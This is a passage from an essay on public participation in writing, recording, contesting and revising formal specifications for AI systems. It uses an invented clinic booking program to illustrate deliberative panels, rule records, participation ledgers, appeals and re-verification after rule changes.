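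5. Drafting: specialists write at least two formal versions of each disputed rule and use software to look for conflicts. They bring every conflict back to the panel as a story about a patient.
6. Check by participants: the panel judges the hidden cases and any traces on which the formal versions differ. The organisers also plant some faulty rules to measure how many the panel catches. If it rejects a rule, the drafters try again.
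7. Binding response: by a fixed date, the ministry adopts the exact text that passed the check, or rejects it on one of the grounds in the mandate and publishes its reasons.

*Deciding how to respond* (2025) sets out a comparable sequence for policymakers assessing an AI system. Participants learn about the mandate, the technology, the values at stake and the starting points for discussion, then agree on definitions and make judgements. The framework is meant to produce a log of arguments rather than numbers. A formal rule on waiting times needs a number, but the log can record why the panel chose 30 days and what might lead it to choose another limit.

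The panel and the specialists who attend the discussions will know what each rule is supposed to mean, so they may read that meaning into a faulty formula. A second group that took no part in the drafting should repeat the check, even though this adds to the cost.

Researchers and companies have tried most of these steps separately:

| Step | Closest trial | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Meta's Oversight Board, with authority over individual posts | A representative public |
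| Selection | Collective Constitutional AI | A formal result |
| Learning | Stanford's deliberation on AI policy, which had briefing materials | Formal rules to learn about |
| Discussion of cases | OpenAI's survey | Group discussion, since participants ranked answers individually |
| Drafting | SLEEC rules for robots | A public, since professionals wrote the rules |
| Check by participants | The final vote in Konya and colleagues' trial | A formal text |
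| Binding response | Meta's Oversight Board | General rules, on which it only advises |

Combining these steps is harder than the table suggests. The SLEEC groups included lawyers, doctors and engineers who worked with the researchers, which is partly why they could check formal rules. In Konya and colleagues' trial, the public could vote on the final text partly because it was in English. A panel would have to check formal rules and vote on the final text, and nobody has shown that an ordinary panel can do both.

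### Lay participants and technical subjects

A common objection is that the public does not know enough about AI. In October 2025, Stanford University tried public deliberation on a fairly technical subject, a Colorado law on AI systems that make predictions and decisions about people. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of the companies that develop and use these systems.

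The organisers compared the results with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Without controls, they could not have separated the effect of the deliberation from that of news everyone saw in the meantime. The groups were large enough to reveal big differences, but if half the people in each group support a proposal, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 9 percentage points nationally and 18 in Colorado. Surveying the same people before and after the deliberation can detect smaller changes.

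The deliberation covered questions much like those in a mandate, such as who should be responsible when a system makes a mistake. This gives some support to asking laypeople about the values in a specification. But a change in opinion does not prove that participants understood the subject better. They also did not have to judge whether a formula matched a sentence of the law, a kind of task that laypeople did badly in the capture-the-flag experiments.

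The objection is therefore much stronger against asking lay people to write or approve formulas than against asking them what a system should do. Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that information critical to AI safety is often spread across many stakeholders.

### Cost and speed

Public processes take money and staff. If ARIA spent the whole budget for its first phase, six teams would get about £570,000 each on average, which would cover research but not a full national process for any system. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says public bodies would also need to protect minority views, hire or train people who understand AI, and develop open-source platforms to avoid depending on vendors. A later version of *Adoption* includes an example guide to commissioning a deliberation from an outside provider, which could save each organisation from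 starting from scratch.

Ovadya and colleagues see the strongest case for a public process where a decision affects outsiders, people cannot easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the expense. They do not want every decision to go through one. A national waiting list meets all three conditions, but the tone of a chatbot's jokes meets none of them for most users, who can ask for a different tone or stop using the chatbot.

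Speed is a more serious problem. OpenAI usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, so a six-month assembly could report after the company has revised the rules twice. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* favours a global, in-person deliberation in as many countries as possible, but only if there are a few years to hold it.

Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes need not be slow if organisations invest in better ones, including processes that use AI to help people deliberate. That may be true of collecting opinions, but it is less convincing for learning and discussion, which better software cannot speed up much.

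A better answer is to separate decisions that change often from those that don't. A panel could decide how much risk of a missed emergency is acceptable, and engineers could revise the rules within that limit as the technology changes. The panel could also decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, such as shutting down the booking agent for a week. Specialists should diagnose the fault on the day, and the panel could later judge whether officials stayed within those bounds.

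### Corporate control

In both company trials, the developer chose the question, organised the process and decided what to do with the answers. Many critics of token participation would object to this even if every participant were well paid and well informed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* gives a related reason for outside input: institutions' incentives often conflict with safety. Malkin and Alnemr's study of deliberations run by technology companies, summarised in The Living Library's *Big tech driven deliberative projects*, examines who commissioned them, why, and what resulted.

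Ovadya and colleagues consider government action crucial but insufficient, because developers know more about their systems and can act sooner, AI crosses borders, and some governments are undemocratic. These are good reasons for companies to consult the public before the law requires it, but they don't justify giving companies the power to ignore the result.

Shareholders, by contrast, may object that a company should not give away such power. Ovadya and colleagues answer that public trust can be worth more to a company than the control it loses, especially if the alternative is stricter regulation. This argument is weakest for rules that would cost the company a great deal, which are also the rules where a promise matters most.

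A company's commitment has to hold even when it becomes inconvenient. An independent organisation could choose the participants and keep the hidden test cases, so that the developer could not select ones that favour it. The developer could also write the grounds for refusal into its bylaws, using the kind of legally implementable procedure that ARIA's call requested. Outsiders could then hold it to a clear rule, but only as long as the company could not easily change the bylaws.

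## Recording, contesting and revising the specification

A specification can go out of date soon after a ministry adopts it, because patients move house, parliament amends the law, or engineers replace the booking program. People who revise a rule two years later need to know why it was written that way, or they may unknowingly undo a hard-won compromise.

### What the record of a rule contains

The table fills in one entry for an invented rule at the clinic.

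| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and version | M-7, version 2, in force from 1 March |
| Formal rule | *always, for every patient p: if the program removes p for absence, then p has missed at least two appointments, the clinic has sent p at least two warnings, and it sent the latest at least 7 days ago* |
| Plain statement | The program may remove you for missing appointments only if you have missed two, we have sent you two warnings, and you have had a week to reply. |
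| Who asked for it | The patients' panel, by 9 votes to 3 |
| Supporting cases | Case 31: two missed appointments, two warnings, no reply for ten days. The panel accepted the removal. Case 44: three missed appointments, no warning. The panel rejected the removal. |
| Overruled objection | Three members wanted to add "and staff have spoken to p". The manager refused because staff had no time for the calls. |
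| Assumption | Warnings reach patients by post. |
| Known gap | The program has no record of hospital stays. |
| Checks | Specification 4.2 passed the conflict checks, and a verifier proved that build 118 of the program obeys it. |
| Next review | September, or sooner if more than 5 per cent of warnings come back |

If the formal rule and the plain statement differ, the program will follow the formal rule. But the panel agreed to the plain statement, so the clinic should normally treat the difference as an error in the formal rule.

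The entry gives the manager's reason for overruling the objection because that reason may stop applying. If the clinic later buys a system that phones patients automatically, the objectors can ask for a new decision. The entry also records the wording they wanted. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has a similar procedure for formal objections. Its staff try to resolve an objection and, if they fail, write a report for a council, which decides. In an older version of its rules, which Dan Connolly quoted in a message about HTML 5, the W3C asked objectors to propose changes that would remove their objection. Few patients could do this in temporal logic, so the clinic's engineer should draft the wording for them.

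Some disagreements will remain after any panel ends. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to record them in the written constitutions that guide national AI models. A provision is "settled" if nobody has a material objection. It is "contested" if good-faith disagreement persists, and the document then includes the minority's wording, who proposed it and why. It is "underdetermined" if the drafters have deliberately left the matter to whoever interprets or deploys the system.

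Anyone who wants a provision marked as contested must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, divides groups rather than individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. One body drafts both the majority and minority versions, because a separate body might write the minority's version badly. If one group's wording is the minority version at every revision, outsiders have reason to ask whether somebody has captured the process.

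These constitutions are written in ordinary language. If the rules were formal, the clinic could also run both versions of M-7 on last year's traces and report the number of removals for which their results differ. The "underdetermined" mark is riskier in a formal specification because a rule that leaves a matter open permits every option, and the engineers will then choose one.

### The participation ledger

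A record like this explains a rule, but it doesn't show whether a participant's contribution still has any effect after the next software update. Mushkani (2026), in *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, proposes a participation ledger for this purpose. It is a machine-readable log that links each contribution to the change it prompted, and the change to a test that engineers can repeat on later versions. Mushkani illustrates it with a workshop in which residents use an image generator to plan a waterfront promenade:

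1. Residents notice that the images leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. A facilitator records the prompt, the residents' reasoning, and the terms of consent and payment.
2. Engineers change the prompt template and a filter on the output. They link the change to a test, which consists of fixed prompts and a scoring guide that participants defined.
3. Version 1 of the model passes the test, but version 2 fails it.
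4. A steward, often from a community organisation, issues a "capability voucher" that pauses image generation until engineers fix the fault and the test passes again.
5. The people who contributed the test receive "participation credits" because it caught the fault. They can remain pseudonymous.

The voucher makes participation enforceable, but only within an organisation that has agreed to honour it. To bind suppliers, Mushkani offers a draft contract clause that makes failure to deliver a proper ledger with each release a material breach. Participants are compensated with a sum recorded as due at the time of each contribution (50 Canadian dollars in a sample entry) and with credits for value that the contribution provides later. Each organisation decides what a credit is worth, so it could be worth nothing.

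The evidence for the ledger is thin. Mushkani examined documents from four urban AI projects and co-wrote papers on three of them. All four described consent only in part, one gave its terms of payment, and none fully documented which contributions led to which changes. Mushkani also checked that software could validate sample ledger entries. The document findings support the complaint that such projects publish poor records, but there is no evidence that a ledger gives participants more influence, because nobody has yet reported using one in a public service.

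The links also depend on engineers being honest, since the links record what engineers say prompted a change. An engineer could leave out an awkward complaint, although the ledger can require a steward to co-sign changes.

The ledger would work better with formal specifications than it does with image generators, because software can determine exactly whether a new version of M-7 still forbids the removal in case 44, whereas people may disagree about whether a picture shows an accessible path.

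### Public specification libraries

A clinic's record helps only that clinic, though many organisations need similar rules. Dantas and colleagues call for a shared, peer-reviewed library of formal rules for AI agents. Its rules might require an agent to confirm a user's identity before opening her data, or to get a person's approval before doing anything irreversible. They want public libraries to list each rule's authors and versions, so that nobody can quietly write a specification in their own interest. A patients' group could then find out whether a hospital or its software supplier wrote the booking agent's rule.

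A library of rules would save work and spread corrections, but it would also spread mistakes. A rule also depends on local facts and definitions. For example, staff can put a patient back on a list after removing her, but she may have lost three months by then, and the clinic still has to decide whether "irreversible" covers her case. Each entry should therefore include the rule's domain assumptions, the cases people used to test it, and any objections.

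Naming a specification's authors does not give anyone else control over it. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026) describes a company that maintains a specification and also develops a product that implements it. Anyone can propose an amendment, and the company publishes the discussion and its decision. The paper acknowledges the conflict of interest and says that such public participation is not shared stewardship. A public library would face the same problem if one supplier decided which amendments to accept.

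### Appeals, petitions and automatic reviews

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) found that people challenge individual outputs of AI systems, particular rules or variables, and the whole way a system frames a problem. Critics of a system in Argentina that predicted teenage pregnancy, for example, argued that it oversimplified a social problem, an objection that no appeal against a single prediction could have settled.

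**An appeal against an outcome.** Suppose the program removes a man from the list after two warnings that both went to his old address, and he appeals. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws lessons from administrative law, asks whether an algorithmic review would simply produce the same decision. Here it would, because the program followed M-7 and its records don't show that the address was out of date. The reviewer therefore needs to be a person who can look at the returned envelopes and put the man back on the list.

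Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a credible appeal also requires an impartial reviewer with access to the full record. The organisation should publish short deadlines, and its silence should not count as a refusal. The decision should come with reasons in the same vocabulary as the published rules. Abiri warns that if an appeal has no real power over the outcome, people learn to see the process as a performance.

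The man also needs different information than the regulator who approved the program did. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that what justifies a system for a whole population may not help one person understand or use a decision. A proof that the program obeys M-7 is useless to him, but the dates and addresses of his two warnings would probably win his case. If the dispute is about a statistical estimate, such as how urgently a patient needs care, an explanation may not be enough. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) distinguishes four levels of challenge and argues that explanations support only the two weakest. Disagreement about the patient among equally accurate models would be stronger evidence.

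The clinic must also decide who may appeal. Administrative law usually lets people challenge a decision only if it has affected them. If the clinic counted only patients on its list as affected, it would exclude the homeless man whom the program could not register.

**A challenge to the rule.** An appeals system can easily correct individual decisions without changing the rule behind them. If the clinic reinstates everyone who appeals but leaves M-7 alone, people who don't know how to appeal will go on losing their places. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed submissions on an AI discussion paper and found that they treated contestability mainly as a way to protect individuals and emphasised human review. Abiri recommends a separate petition to change a rule, with a duty to respond, and a public register of appeals, their outcomes and any resulting amendments. At the clinic, anyone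 should be able to petition, including the receptionist who opens the returned letters. The petition should go to whoever had authority over the original choice. The panel could reconsider how many warnings are fair, but only parliament could change a limit set by statute.

Some reviews should start without a petition. Suppose the clinic expects reviewers to reverse 5 per cent of appealed removals. If they reverse 10 of the next 100, the clinic should review the rule, since there is only about a 3 per cent chance of at least 10 reversals if the true rate is still 5 per cent. But people who never received a warning may not know that they can appeal, so the clinic also needs a measure that doesn't depend on complaints, such as the share of letters returned undelivered. It could also phone a random sample of removed patients each quarter. If the clinic sets these triggers in advance, a manager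 cannot dismiss each complaint as an isolated case.

### Checking everything again after one change

Suppose the letters trigger a review, and the panel gives patients 14 days to reply to a warning instead of 7. Only one number in M-7 changes. But another rule, M-8, requires the program to remove a patient within 10 days of a second missed appointment unless staff excuse the absence. If the second warning goes out *w* days after that appointment, the program can obey both rules when

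*w* + 7 ≤ 10

so the clinic has up to three days to send the warning. After the change, the condition becomes *w* + 14 ≤ 10, which is impossible. Nobody edited M-8, yet every unexcused second absence now forces the program to break a rule.

The engineers therefore have to rerun all of Kolyakov and colleagues' checks on the whole set of rules, including the redundancy check. Feng and colleagues check for redundancy last because conflicts can affect it, and they warn that redundant rules make later changes harder to manage. For example, if a second rule also imposed a seven-day wait and the panel later shortened the wait to five days only in M-7, the second rule would still block removals until day seven.

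Revising a specification can also invalidate existing proofs. Let S and S′ be the sets of traces allowed by the old and new specifications. Which proofs still hold depends on how S and S′ are related.

| Change | What still holds | What engineers must prove again |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter: S′ ⊆ S | The requirement R follows from the specification and the domain assumptions D | The program obeys the specification |
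| Looser: S ⊆ S′ | The program obeys the specification | R follows from the specification and D |
| Neither | Nothing automatically | Both |

The change to M-7 makes the specification stricter, so a program that removes patients on day 8 no longer complies. A proof can also lose its value even if no rule changes. If the post becomes unreliable, the assumption about warnings is false. If engineers update the program, the old proof describes software that the clinic no longer runs.

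The clinic must also decide what happens to cases already in progress. In an example from *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, a patient's new consent settings take effect while a system is monitoring her outdoors. They forbid the monitoring, but another rule requires it to continue, so the controller is stuck. At the clinic, a patient might be on day 8 after his second warning when the 14-day rule takes effect. The amendment should specify which version of the rule applies to him.

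*EIO-Agents* (2026), which presents a specification for evaluating AI agents, includes such checks in its amendment process. Anyone who wants to change a rule's meaning must list what the change affects. The public then has at least 14 days to comment, and a new release requires regenerated test records and the maintainers' approval. The clinic could add the panel's past cases to those tests. If a revised rule changes the verdict on a past case, the panel should see that case before approving the revision.

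### Privacy, stability and gaming

A record that traces every rule to a person can expose that person. Mushkani lists surveillance and penalties for dissent among the ledger's risks, and recommends pseudonyms, restricted access and separate storage for sensitive details. Pseudonyms offer little protection in a small group. If only one of the panel's 12 members has no fixed address, people at the clinic will know who told the story about the shelter. A receptionist who objects to her manager's rule risks even more. The public version of the record can often attribute an objection to "a member of staff", while an independent reviewer keeps the details.

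The ledger's log is also meant to be permanent, so that nobody can rewrite it unnoticed, yet participants may want to withdraw. Storing personal accounts outside the log makes it possible to delete them, but deleting an account also removes the justification for any rule that rests on it. The organiser could replace the account with an invented case that has the same relevant facts and ask the panel to judge it.

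Stability also conflicts with responsiveness. Beltoft and colleagues note that a constitution that changes too easily stops constraining anyone, while a rigid one comes to misrepresent its society. They would keep basic commitments relatively fixed and let operational provisions change more often. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a format for reporting AI evaluations, supports both the old and new versions for at least 90 days after a major change. It also keeps rejected and withdrawn proposals permanently, which can save people from repeating an old debate. The clinic can keep a similar archive, but it can't apply two versions at once because a patient is either on the list or off it. It can instead announce a new rule before it takes effect, except when the old one is causing serious harm.

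Publishing rules also helps people exploit them. If the clinic announces that the words "chest pain" in a referral make a patient urgent, some doctors will start using them more freely. Keeping the rule secret would prevent this, but then patients could not challenge it. It is usually better to publish the rule and check a sample of referrals. The organiser can also release the hidden test cases once the drafters have finished.

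People can also manipulate the review process. Beltoft and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens who propose and challenge provisions of a constitution, and a committee of 50, half developers and half citizens drawn by lot. When dishonest citizens proposed harmful provisions, the process met the researchers' standard until more than 55 per cent of citizens were dishonest. When they instead flooded the committee with false claims of disagreement, the process met the standard with up to 80 per cent dishonest, but the flooding caused delays. Averaged over all levels of dishonesty, only 40 per cent of harmless proposals got into the constitution in time under flooding, compared with 67 per cent when dishonest citizens proposed harmful provisions.

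These thresholds offer little reassurance, because the simulation assumes that every developer on the committee is honest. That assumption nearly guarantees the finding that more seats for developers make the process safer, and it doesn't hold for a company that profits from a lax rule. The workload result is more useful. Even with no dishonest citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting after 100 rounds, because the committee could handle only 20 a round. A clinic that invites petitions needs to budget for people to answer them.

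### What a certificate should say

Once the proofs are complete, the clinic or its supplier will probably want to announce that the program is "formally verified". Dantas and colleagues warn of a "completeness illusion", in which a certificate leads people to expect safety even though the specification leaves out something that matters. They say that verification should offer a partial guarantee that depends on how complete the specification is. For the clinic, a suitable certificate might read:

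*Build 118 of the booking program obeys version 4.2 of the clinic's specification, provided that warnings reach patients by post and the other listed assumptions hold. The specification does not take account of hospital stays or cover people who cannot register. This certificate does not state that the program is safe or fair.*

Without the version number, a supplier could loosen M-7, prove the program against the weaker rule and still call it "verified". *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* also ties conformance claims to a particular version. The list of gaps shows patients what the proof leaves out, though it can include only known gaps.

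Software can enforce some of this wording. *EIO-Agents* tests its own verifier by inserting 31 defects into a valid record, including a summary with the word "compliant", and the verifier must catch them all. The clinic's publishing system could reject a certificate that lacks a version number or a list of assumptions. It could also automatically suspend the certificate when engineers install build 119, until a verifier has checked the new build.
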